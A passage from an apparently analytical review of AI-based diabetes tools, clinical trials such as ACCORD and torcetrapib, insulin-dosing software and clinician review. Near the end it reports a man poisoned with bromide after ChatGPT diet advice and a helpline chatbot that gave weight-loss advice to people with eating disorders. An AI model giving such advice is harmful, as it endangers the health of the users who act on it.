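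Researchers usually justify a non-inferiority trial by pointing to earlier evidence that the existing treatment works. The DPP provides such evidence, but for a more intensive programme. Half of its lifestyle group had lost 7% of their weight after 24 weeks, whereas only 20% of those referred to human coaches in the newer trial had lost 5% after a year. The participants and the timing differed, and a referral that people may ignore will do less than a case manager who sees them every week or two. Even so, the 58% reduction in diabetes from the original trial may not apply to the newer human-led programme, and therefore may not apply to the app either.

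A year is also too short to test maintenance. In the DPP, the lifestyle group had lost an average of 7 kilograms after a year, but regained most of it afterwards. A 12-month trial won't show whether people who use the app regain weight faster or more slowly than people with a coach.

The evidence for other AI programmes is weaker. Ekwunife and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found 11, of which this was the only randomised trial. Ten of the 11 evaluated commercial products. One study reported a weight loss of 4.1% after a year, based on only the 414 of 3,933 users who supplied a weight at that point. People who have regained weight or given up are probably less likely to weigh themselves and send in the result.

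### A digital twin with a care team

Another trial tested Twin Precision Treatment, a more intensive programme, in people who already had type 2 diabetes. The programme, sold by Twin Health, uses a continuous glucose monitor and other sensors to build a digital twin, a model of how one person's body responds to food and activity. An app then recommends meals, exercise, sleep and relaxation. Of the systems tested in randomised trials of lifestyle change, it is one of the closest to a counterfactual tool, because it is meant to predict how each patient will respond.

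According to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes*, researchers there assigned 100 patients to the programme and 50 to usual care. After 12 months, 71% of patients in the programme and 2.4% of those in usual care had an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin.

Patients in the programme also lost more weight, 8.6% against 4.6% in the comparison group, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Using AI to manage diabetes improves outcomes*. Twin Health's *Personalized care, significant results* gives the losses as 27 and 10 pounds. These figures are hard to reconcile with the percentages, because together they imply starting weights of about 314 and 217 pounds, and two randomly assigned groups should not have started almost 100 pounds apart. The percentages seem more reliable.

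A difference of 71% to 2.4% is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from how actively each group's doctors tried to withdraw drugs. To meet the outcome, patients needed low glucose and had to have stopped glucose-lowering drugs other than metformin. A patient in usual care with an HbA1c of 6.3% on metformin and one other drug would count as a failure, though her doctor might see no reason to change a prescription that was working. The trial report, *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* (2025), found that use of glucose-lowering drugs fell markedly in the programme group but not in usual care, although this comparison was post hoc (not planned in advance).

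Withdrawing medication while keeping HbA1c below 6.5% is a real benefit to patients, who are spared side effects and costs. Twin Health also reports a substantial fall in HbA1c of 1.3 points for its programme. But these results depended on people as well as an app. A registry entry reproduced in BiotechHunter's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment* describes live coaching on nutrition, exercise, sleep and breathing. TechTarget adds that the company's care team monitors patients' data and works with their own doctors on changes to treatment. This supervision matters for safety as well as results, because if a patient on insulin starts eating much less carbohydrate, someone has to reduce the dose before it causes hypoglycaemia.

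The two groups therefore differed in sensors, app, coaching and clinical supervision, as well as the digital twin. People can learn from a glucose monitor alone which meals raise their glucose. A coach can help them keep up the changes, and a care team can stop a drug that is no longer needed. The trial report attributes the results to the combination of sensors and coaching, and the evidence doesn't support a more specific claim. To measure what the twin adds, researchers would have to give both groups the same monitors, coaches and rules for withdrawing drugs, and let only one group's coaches see the twin's predictions.

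The trial's registry entry lists Cleveland Clinic as the lead sponsor and Twin Health as a collaborator. In the Healthcare Innovation interview *Using ‘Digital Twins’ to Address Chronic Metabolic Conditions*, a Twin Health executive said "we built the protocol" and called the trial very important for demonstrating the company's results. Random assignment protects against some kinds of bias, but it doesn't prevent trial designers from choosing an outcome that suits the product.

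The main results cover one year. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*, another copy of the registry entry, describes an optional second year in which programme patients could continue and usual-care patients could switch to the programme. The listed completion date was 29 November 2026. Results from that year could show whether people on the programme keep their glucose down, but there will be no comparison group once the usual-care patients have switched. People who choose to continue are also likely to be those who were doing well.

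### Why people lapse

In the DPP, support seems to have slowed weight regain without preventing it. People began regaining weight during the original trial, while most were still seeing a case manager every month. They also regained weight after the individual sessions ended, when attendance at the group sessions was low. Losing support is the most obvious reason for a lapse, and the researchers think that less intensive treatment may have made it harder to stick to the programme.

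Work and family also make a programme harder to keep up. Participants who were 60 or over when they joined attended about twice as many follow-up sessions as those under 45, and the researchers suggest that jobs and child care partly explain this. Over ten years, the lifestyle programme reduced diabetes by 49% in the older group. Sweetch's heaviest users were also older, with a median age of 65, compared with 52 among the lightest users. An app removes the journey to a session, but people with jobs and children still have to find time to exercise.

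Some programmes try to avoid overwhelming people at the start. The DPP spread its lessons over 24 weeks. An early version of Sweetch began with physical activity and added other goals as people met the first one. This is sensible, though neither trial compared introducing goals gradually with setting them all on the first day. A counterfactual search presents all the changes at once, because its solution is a single set of values.

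The body also resists weight loss. A lighter person burns less energy, so the same diet has less and less effect, and people who have lost weight tend to be hungrier. A simplified model shows what this means for maintenance. Suppose a woman eats $c$ kilocalories a day less than before, each kilogram she loses lowers the energy she burns by 25 kilocalories a day, and a kilogram of body weight stores 7,700 kilocalories. Her total weight loss $L$ then changes according to

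$$7700\,\frac{dL}{dt} = c - 25L.$$

If she eats 250 kilocalories a day less, she loses 6.9 kilograms in the first year, close to the DPP average. To stay at that weight, she has to permanently eat about 170 kilocalories a day less than she used to. If she gradually goes back to eating only 50 less, she will end up 2 kilograms below her original weight, which is roughly where the lifestyle group was after ten years. She would still be eating less than before, and might well feel that she was keeping to her diet.

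### A target weight and a programme

A counterfactual with a BMI of 31.6 instead of 34 includes none of this. It does not state who will help her, what she should do in the first week, what it will cost or how much less she must eat in the third year. A designer who adds the DPP's results to such a tool also has to be careful about which action the trial tested. The researchers randomly assigned people to a programme, not to a weight. The trial therefore estimates

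$$E[Y(\text{offered the programme})],$$

the average outcome if people are offered 16 lessons and continuing support, including those who stop coming. A tool that sets BMI to 31.6 needs

$$E[Y(\text{BMI} = 31.6 \text{ from now on})],$$

which nobody can assign. Knowler and colleagues also note that their trial was not designed to separate the effects of diet, activity and weight loss. Giving a simulated patient the average weight loss from the trial, as Lenatti did, is a reasonable shortcut for a large population. For one patient it hides the most important uncertainty, which is whether she will be among the 38% who kept to the goal.

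Allowing for how many people keep to a plan could reverse a recommendation. Suppose one plan aims for a loss of 7 kilograms and another for 12, and each kilogram lost lowers the risk of diabetes by 16%. If everyone follows them perfectly, the first plan lowers risk by 70% and the second by 88%. But if 38% of people keep to the first plan, a hypothetical 10% keep to the second and everyone else loses nothing, the average reductions are 27% and 9%. In practice, people who miss a goal often lose some weight. To rank plans this way, a tool would need evidence on how many people keep to each one, rather than the adherence that Lee and colleagues inferred from past variation in steps and sleep.

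A counterfactual tool would also stop recommending changes once a patient reaches the target weight, because the model would then classify her as low-risk and the smallest change needed would be zero. In the DPP, people began to regain weight at about this point.

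## When reaching the target does harm: intensive glucose lowering and raised HDL cholesterol

Patients who reach a target and stay there can still be harmed. In several large trials, doctors moved a biomarker in the direction that population studies link to better health, and the patients did no better or died sooner. These trials did not use counterfactuals, but they tested the assumption behind target values like Lenatti's, that a patient whose measurements come to match a healthier person's will also have that person's risk.

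### Near-normal glucose in the ACCORD trial

The Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial recruited 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62, they had typically had diabetes for about ten years, and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. All had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) report the results in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*.

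The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to intensive treatment, which aimed for a normal HbA1c, below 6.0%. The rest had a standard target of 7.0% to 7.9%. Doctors could choose any combination of drugs. They saw the intensive group monthly at first, then every two months, and changed its treatment about twice as often as the standard group's.

More people died in the intensive group (257) than in the standard group (203), although population studies had given good reason to expect a benefit. In those studies, each extra percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12% to 14% more deaths. A model that had learned this association would predict about 13% fewer deaths at an HbA1c of 6.4% than at 7.5%, the levels the two groups reached. Given the 203 deaths in the standard group, that would mean about 178 in the intensive group.

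| | Intensive | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5,128 | 5,123 |
| Median HbA1c after one year | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 (5.0%) | 203 (4.0%) |
| Deaths from cardiovascular causes | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Hypoglycaemia needing medical help, per year | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Average weight gain after three years | 3.5 kg | 0.4 kg |

The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). That amounts to one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively for three and a half years. In January 2008 the independent safety committee decided that this harm outweighed any potential benefit. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early and moved everyone to the standard target.

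The intensive group had fewer heart attacks but more cardiovascular deaths, so a model that predicted only non-fatal heart attacks would have made the treatment look like a success. On the trial's main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to Wiki Journal Club's summary of the trial's tables, 27.8% of the intensive group gained more than 10 kilograms, compared with 14.1% of the standard group.

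After about nine years, intensive treatment had no clear effect on deaths from any cause, according to *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*. Cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more frequent in the intensively treated group.

### Why more people died

The trial's records give little support to the idea that hypoglycaemia caused the extra deaths, although *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 review, still describes it as the likely cause. In *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) counted 816 people in the intensive group and 256 in the standard group who had at least one severe episode in which they needed somebody's help. In both groups, these people were more likely to die than other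 participants.

To estimate how many deaths hypoglycaemia could explain, Bonds and colleagues used the formula

$$\text{share of deaths} = \frac{v(RR-1)}{v(RR-1)+1},$$

where $v$ is the share of people who had a severe episode and $RR$ is their risk of death relative to everyone else. They arrived at 15 deaths in the intensive group and 10 in the standard group. Hypoglycaemia would then account for only five of the 57 extra deaths in their analysis. (Applying the formula to their published counts gives about three.) Even these few deaths may have had another cause, since people who are already frail may be more prone to severe episodes.

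The participants measured their glucose with finger pricks, so a fatal low during the night could have gone unrecorded. Reviewers judged that hypoglycaemia had definitely contributed to one death, but they seldom had a glucose reading from the time of death.

Another theory is that glucose fell too fast. In the first four months, HbA1c fell by about 1.4 points in the intensive group and 0.6 in the standard group. But Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found no sign that people with the largest falls in the first year were more likely to die. In the intensive group, the risk seemed to be highest for those whose HbA1c had barely fallen.

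They also found little evidence that low glucose itself was the problem. Within the intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c was associated with a 66% higher risk of death. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only for people whose average stayed above 7%. The harm may therefore have come from pursuing the target without reaching it, as doctors added drugs and raised doses for patients who were not responding. A counterfactual tool that kept showing such a patient the same target could encourage the same escalation in treatment.

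This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The researchers randomly assigned people to a target, not to the HbA1c they achieved. Those whose glucose stayed high may have been sicker to begin with or have missed more doses, and either could have made them more likely to die.

The intensive group also took more drugs of every class. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that was already controversial, was particularly suspected because 91% of the intensive group had taken it, compared with 58% of the standard group. Hoogwerf (2008), one of the trial's investigators, wrote in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* that the early analyses did not support blaming it. A harmful interaction between several drugs at high doses would be much harder to detect, because doctors chose the combinations to suit each patient.

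Chance may also account for some of the excess deaths. Gerstein and colleagues ran 15 tests on secondary outcomes and subgroups, and calculate a 54% chance of at least one falsely significant result. The result for deaths was only just significant. A later reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reaches the opposite conclusion after adjusting for people who switched treatment. It depends on modelling assumptions that the original comparison of the two groups did not need, so it justifies caution about what caused the deaths but not a return to the target.

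### Two trials without the extra deaths

Two other large trials of intensive glucose control reported their results in the same year. Treatment in ADVANCE was based on gliclazide, a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin, and the target HbA1c was 6.5% or lower. In the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), Duckworth, Abraira and colleagues (2008) studied veterans whose diabetes had responded poorly to earlier treatment. The HbA1c figures below are medians from the review *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*.

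| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Average years with diabetes | 10 | 8 | 11.5 |
| HbA1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c, but only ACCORD had significantly more deaths, so an HbA1c of 6.4% is unlikely to be dangerous in itself. ADVANCE participants started at 7.2%, so they needed a smaller reduction, and they took a different mix of drugs. VADT was too small for its confidence interval to rule out either a moderate benefit or the harm seen in ACCORD.

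None of the three trials found a significant reduction in its main cardiovascular outcome while intensive treatment continued. *Intensified glycemic control by HbA1c for patients with coronary heart disease* reports that ADVANCE did find fewer complications overall (18.1% against 20.0%), mostly because of less damage to small blood vessels. ACP (2015) reports that the former intensive group in VADT had 17% fewer major cardiovascular events at ten years, but no fewer deaths.

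Patients who start intensive treatment earlier seem to do better. *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* cites long-term results in which people with recently diagnosed type 2 diabetes had fewer cardiovascular events ten years after intensive treatment. Keeping HbA1c below 7% also reduces damage to small blood vessels in both types of diabetes. The harm in ACCORD came from one way of pursuing a very low target in people with long-standing diabetes and high cardiovascular risk, so it does not justify leaving high glucose untreated in newly diagnosed patients.

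### Drugs that raised HDL cholesterol

People with high HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so it became known as good cholesterol, and risk models predict lower risk when it is higher. The drug torcetrapib seemed to offer an easy way to raise it. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) gave 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk a statin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in those taking torcetrapib. Almost any heart-risk calculator would have lowered their estimated risk.

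They had 25% more cardiovascular events than the comparison group and a 58% higher rate of death. The researchers had planned to follow participants for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician. Daniel Rader, senior author of the first published paper on the drug, told JCI that people had legitimately questioned how much it would help, but that he had not expected it to increase deaths.

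Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg. At the multiplier of 1.025 per mmHg in Sperrin and colleagues' model, this would produce about 14% more cardiovascular events. The observed increase was larger, even though lower LDL was expected to reduce events. The drug may have had other side effects, or the extra HDL may not have worked normally. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) describes both possibilities, and Barter and colleagues could not rule out either.

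Niacin, a B vitamin that changes cholesterol levels at high doses, failed less dramatically. In the HPS2-THRIVE trial, 25,673 people with vascular disease took either niacin or a placebo in addition to treatment that had already lowered their LDL. The niacin tablets also contained laropiprant, which reduces the flushing that niacin causes. Landray, Haynes and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Extended-Release Niacin with Laropiprant in High-Risk Patients*, report that niacin raised HDL by 6 mg/dL and lowered LDL by 10 mg/dL on average. They would have expected these changes to prevent about 10% of major vascular events, based on earlier evidence. The observed reduction was 4%, which could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval barely includes 10%, so the trial does not rule out a small benefit.

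The harms were clearer. Among participants without diabetes, 5.7% of those taking niacin developed it, compared with 4.3% of those taking the placebo, an increase of about a third. Niacin also made existing diabetes harder to control, and serious infections and bleeding were more common among those taking it. Some of these harms may be due to laropiprant, although an earlier trial of niacin alone also found more infections.

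These results raise a problem for Lenatti's diabetes-prevention targets, which include HDL. Niacin lowered weight, blood pressure, LDL and triglycerides and raised HDL, improving at least five of the seven biomarkers that Lenatti's method could change, yet it made diabetes more likely. Lenatti's model might have detected the added risk if fasting glucose had risen enough, but a patient could still reach an HDL target in a way that raises their risk of the disease they hoped to avoid.

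Many people could not tolerate niacin. A third of those who started it in a trial period dropped out before random assignment, mainly because of side effects. The published rates of harm therefore come from people who had already taken it for several weeks without serious trouble.

### The same number by different means

A simple equation separates what a biomarker contributes from everything else a treatment does:

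$$\log(\text{HR}_a) = \beta\,\Delta B + \delta_a.$$

Here $\text{HR}_a$ is the hazard ratio for treatment $a$, $\Delta B$ is the change in the biomarker, and $\beta$ is the effect of changing it by one unit. The last term, $\delta_a$, covers the treatment's other effects, such as side effects and interactions with other drugs. A target value specifies $\Delta B$ but not the treatment, so it does not determine $\delta_a$. Sperrin and colleagues assume that equal changes in a risk factor bring equal benefit, which sets $\delta_a$ to zero unless a designer adds a direct effect.

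The population figures imply that the fall in HbA1c in ACCORD should have multiplied the risk of death by about 0.87. If so, the rest of the strategy must have multiplied it by about 1.40 to give the observed 1.22. Alternatively, the fall in HbA1c may have had no effect on deaths within three and a half years, in which case the rest of the strategy multiplied the risk by 1.22. The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, a model could have predicted untreated people's risk accurately and still been wrong about what would happen to people who followed its advice.

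The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, an older trial, illustrates how much the choice of drug might matter. Hoogwerf calculates that obese patients assigned to metformin had 13.5 deaths per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 18.9 for those given insulin or older drugs that stimulate its release, and 20.6 for those treated mainly with diet. But in a later part of the trial, patients who added metformin to one of the older drugs had a higher death rate than those who took the older drug alone (30.3 against 19.1), though this difference could be due to chance. A recommendation to take metformin may therefore be incomplete without information about the patient's other prescriptions.

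Most patients in the Twin Precision Treatment programme reached an HbA1c below 6.5% while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin. The ACCORD patients reached a similar level by taking more drugs. A counterfactual that sets HbA1c to 6.4% would describe both groups equally well. The Twin programme is probably much safer in this respect, but its trial was too small and short to measure any effect on deaths.

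### Biomarkers with better evidence

Some biomarkers are more reliable guides to treatment. Landray and colleagues cite an analysis of 26 statin trials with 170,000 participants, from which they estimate that lowering LDL by 10 mg/dL prevents 5% to 6% of major vascular events. Trials of blood pressure tablets also show a clear benefit, and Lin and colleagues used a published estimate of a 27% reduction in cardiovascular risk. The evidence supports a tool that recommends either kind of drug to a suitable patient much more strongly than one that recommends a higher HDL.

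The evidence is still specific to particular treatments. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol by a quarter, but this did not protect the people taking it. The patient's starting cholesterol level matters too. In the Coronary Drug Project, conducted before statins were available, niacin reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 19% in people whose total cholesterol averaged 253 mg/dL. In HPS2-THRIVE, the average was already down to 128 mg/dL, so patients had much less to gain from niacin.

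Treating several risk factors together can also reduce deaths. In Steno-2, a Danish trial, 160 people with type 2 diabetes received either conventional care or intensive treatment of glucose, cholesterol and blood pressure, along with aspirin and lifestyle advice. Hoogwerf reports 22.5 deaths per 1,000 patient-years over 13 years with intensive treatment and 37.6 with conventional care. The trial cannot show how much of the difference came from lower glucose.

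### Targets that depend on the patient

Guidelines now adjust glucose targets to the person. The usual HbA1c target is below 7%, but a Diabetes on the Net factsheet on the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards describes goals that vary with age, health and ability to function. Younger people with recent diabetes and no severe complications can aim lower. Doctors should relax the target for older people and for those with long-standing diabetes, several other illnesses or a history of severe hypoglycaemia, according to the 2026 review *Progress in research on the association between glucose metabolism disorders and intracranial and extracranial atherosclerotic stenosis*. The American Diabetes Association has also tightened its blood pressure goals for people at high cardiovascular or kidney risk and loosened them for most older adults.

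*Minimising harms of tight glycaemic control in older patients* notes that many experts now regard an HbA1c target of 7% or lower as overtreatment in older adults, especially when patients use insulin or sulfonylureas such as gliclazide to reach it. Diet alone carries far less risk of hypoglycaemia, so an HbA1c that is too low for a patient on insulin may be fine for someone of the same age who takes no diabetes drugs.

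Suppose two people have an HbA1c of 7.4%. One is 45, was diagnosed last year and takes metformin. The other is 82, takes insulin and has twice needed an ambulance for hypoglycaemia. A counterfactual search with a single threshold of 7% would recommend the same reduction in HbA1c for both. The first might well benefit, but the second may need less insulin and a higher HbA1c. The search could never recommend that, because it counts only lower values as an improvement.

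## Advice with and without a clinician's review: an insulin trial, a poisoning and the rules for software

A doctor who knew both patients would not give the 82-year-old on insulin the same glucose target as the 45-year-old on metformin. Developers often rely on such judgement as a safeguard, proposing that a clinician check a model's advice before a patient acts on it. Insulin dosing is a good test of this safeguard because researchers have run randomised trials of software that suggests doses.

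In the 2020 ADVICE4U trial, Nimri and colleagues studied 108 people aged 10 to 21 who had type 1 diabetes and used insulin pumps. Participants received changes to their insulin doses every three weeks for six months. A program called DreaMed Advisor Pro guided the changes for half of them, and physicians from specialised academic centres did so for the rest. Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) describes how the program looks for patterns in glucose readings, meals and doses. It can suggest a different meal, correction or basal dose, or a change in habits such as when to take insulin. GlyTwin, by contrast, tries to correct one meal at a time.

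| | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Readings below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 2 |
| Episodes of diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 | 1 |
| Average bolus insulin per day | 29.6 units | 26.6 units |

The software was non-inferior to the physicians on both glucose measures. The gap in time in range was about 20 minutes a day. All three severe events occurred in the physicians' group, including one of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin. This is weak evidence that the software was safer. If both approaches were equally safe and the events happened to three different people, all three would fall in the physicians' group about one time in eight. The software group took 11% more bolus insulin and had slightly more very low glucose readings.

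Expert physicians adjusting doses every three weeks are a demanding comparison, since most patients get much less attention. But both groups spent only about half the day in the target range, and the usual goal is at least 70%.

The trial does not show what a doctor's review adds to the software, because it did not compare patients who received the program's advice after a doctor had checked it with patients who received it unchecked. Healio gives no figure for how often doctors altered the program's suggestions. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a systematic review, notes that the developers did not fully disclose the algorithm, so a doctor would have had limited information for checking how it produced its suggestions.

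### Newer insulin trials

A later trial in Chinese hospitals did record how often physicians accepted the software's advice. The software suggested insulin doses for adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes, while senior endocrinologists chose the doses for a comparison group. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the software's recommendations, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Over five days, the two groups had similar glucose levels, and the software did not increase hypoglycaemia.

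The same review covers three trials in which patients received advice at home. One tested a voice assistant that asked people with type 2 diabetes for their morning glucose and told them how to change their basal insulin, using rules that clinicians had approved. The other two tested ABC4D and PEPPER, programs that learn from a person's previous meals to suggest a bolus for the next one.

Two trials of weekly advice have also reported results. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (2025) describes an app, tested on 84 adults, for people with type 1 diabetes who inject their insulin. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) reports on a University of Virginia algorithm for type 2 diabetes.

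| Source of advice | Compared with | Outcome | Software | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software, type 2 | Senior endocrinologists | Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Voice assistant, type 2 | Standard care | Achieved glucose control | 81.3% | 25.0% |
| Weekly algorithm, type 2 | Self-monitoring | Time in range, before and after | 54.1% to 75.3% | 50.2% to 55.3% |
| Weekly app, type 1 | Ordinary bolus calculator | HbA1c, before and after | 8.6% to 8.1% | 8.6% to 8.5% |
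| PEPPER, type 1 | Ordinary bolus calculator | Time in range | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| ABC4D, type 1 | Ordinary bolus calculator | Change in daytime time in range | +0.1 points | +1.9 points |

The software did about as well as specialists and often better than care in which doses seldom changed. People using the voice assistant averaged 7.3 dose adjustments in eight weeks, compared with 1.6 for those in standard care. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, while more than half of those in standard care had not reached theirs after 56 days. Frequent adjustment may therefore explain much of the benefit, and a nurse who telephoned every few days might get similar results.

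Advice about individual meals has a weaker record. The differences for PEPPER and ABC4D were small enough to be due to chance. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes another randomised trial, with 80 participants, in which Bisio and colleagues tested software that gave advice on each dose and suggested periodic changes to treatment. They found no significant difference in time in range or HbA1c. The simulation-assisted calculator that Builes-Montaño and colleagues tested is an exception, because it improved time in range and reduced hypoglycaemic events, according to *Artificial intelligence-driven therapeutics for disease modification in type 1 diabetes*. GlyTwin also gives advice about individual meals, so it may not match the results of the weekly programs.

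Severe hypoglycaemia was absent or no more common with the software in these trials, which is reassuring. But most were small and lasted no more than three months, so they could easily have missed an uncommon harm. The weekly type 1 trial had 42 people on the app. If the true rate of severe episodes were one patient in 50 over 12 weeks, a group of that size would have none about 43% of the time.

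Patients in the ABC4D trial also judged the advice for themselves. They accepted 78.7% of the program's recommended meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and made larger cuts to the program's doses. Their caution may have prevented some episodes of low blood sugar or kept the program from working, and we can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

### When doctors approve almost everything

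The hospital doctors' 98.9% approval rate is just as ambiguous. They declined about 11 of every 1,000 recommendations, so they could have caught every unsafe one if there were five per 1,000, but would have missed at least nine if there were 20. Doctors who approved recommendations without reading them would have had an even higher approval rate. The patients did well, which suggests that the software rarely made serious mistakes.

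Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warns about it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance for developers. The bias can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice, or to miss a problem because the software gave no prompt. The risk is greater when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has less time to consider anything else.

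Reviewing recommendations can help with only the first of these errors. Of every 100 patients who later developed diabetes, for example, Lenatti's original classifier counted 36 as low risk. A doctor who waited for the software to identify people at risk might never discuss prevention with them.

Researchers could measure how well review works by mixing unsafe recommendations into recorded cases and counting how many the reviewers reject. GlyTwin's developers already plan to begin by having clinicians judge suggestions for recorded meals, so they could add this test without putting anyone at risk. They should also vary how many suggestions each clinician judges, because a clinician who catches most errors when there is little to review may catch far fewer at the end of a long list.

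Reviewers need the right information as well as enough attention. These are some common kinds of advice, with facts that could make each one dangerous:

| Advice | What the reviewer needs to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Take more insulin | Kidney function | Failing kidneys clear insulin more slowly, so each dose lasts longer |
| Eat much less carbohydrate | Other diabetes drugs | An unchanged dose of insulin or a sulfonylurea can then cause hypoglycaemia |
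| Lose 7% of your weight | Pregnancy | Deliberate weight loss may harm the pregnancy |
| Count calories every day | Past or present eating disorder | Counting can worsen the disorder or bring it back |
| Walk 3,000 more steps a day | Frailty, falls or a foot ulcer | The patient may fall, or the ulcer may not heal |
| Use a potassium-based salt substitute | Kidney disease and some blood pressure tablets | Potassium can rise to a level that disturbs the heart's rhythm |

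Almost none of these facts are inputs to the models that Lenatti, Arefeen or Lee and their colleagues built, so a reviewer who sees only the inputs and the recommendation would miss most of these dangers too. A reviewer is likely to help most by checking the rest of the medical record or talking to the patient.

Software could check some of the record automatically. One FDA example is a program that warns doctors not to prescribe certain beta blockers, a type of heart drug, to patients with asthma. Another flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, which is more dangerous when potassium is low. PEPPER also had automatic limits, which restricted 5% of recommended boluses for a typical user. Fatigue doesn't affect such checks, but they depend on someone having recorded the relevant fact, and many people with an eating disorder have never told a doctor about it.

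### Bromide in place of table salt

In August 2025, doctors at the University of Washington published the case of a 60-year-old man who had followed dietary advice without any review. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months.

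Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he had bought the sodium bromide online. The compound caused bromism, which is poisoning from long exposure to bromide, and he went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* adds that he thought his neighbour was poisoning him and that he tried to escape. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, and BOOM notes that bromism was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century.

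The doctors could not verify what ChatGPT told him. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the chatbot may have given a correct answer about chemistry that he took as advice about food. Or it may have recommended bromide as a seasoning. The case is good evidence that bromide made him ill, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot was to blame, and a single case can't show how often such things happen.

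The change was feasible because he could order the substance online, and he kept it up for three months. His only aim was to remove chloride, and the substitution did that. A counterfactual risk model, which ChatGPT is not, can fail in much the same way. For example, its search might recommend stopping blood pressure tablets to lower a risk score.

A pharmacist would have stopped the man if he had asked one. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, referred Live Science to terms stating that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition and that users should not treat its output as their only source of information. Live Science's later article on the case, *Diagnostic dilemma*, quotes similar terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which instruct professionals to use their own judgement. A doctor can do that, but such a warning does little to replace review for someone who does not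 know that bromide is poisonous and so has little reason to seek a second opinion.

In an earlier case, in 2023, an American eating-disorder organisation withdrew its helpline chatbot because it had given weight-loss advice. This chatbot was not a counterfactual risk model either. Losing weight was a central goal of the Diabetes Prevention Program, where it did a lot of good, but the same advice could be very harmful to someone with anorexia. A filter for dangerous substances, which would have caught the bromide, would have missed this advice because the danger depended on who was asking. A developer who offers a chatbot to people with eating disorders already knows who the users are and can rule out weight-loss advice for all of them.

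### The cost of checking every suggestion

Reviewing each of GlyTwin's suggestions would take a lot of time. Its 50 participants had 1,220 meals that led to high glucose over about 26 days, or about one per person per day. A clinic with 200 similar patients might have to review 190 suggestions a day. At two minutes each, that would take more than six hours, and patients would need each answer before eating. If changes were made every three weeks, as in ADVICE4U, the same clinic would have nine or ten reviews a day, and they would not be urgent.

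A rough calculation can help in deciding where review is worthwhile. If a share $p$ of suggestions would cause harm and the reviewer catches a share $s$ of those, the number of reviews needed to prevent one harm is

$$N = \frac{1}{p\,s}.$$

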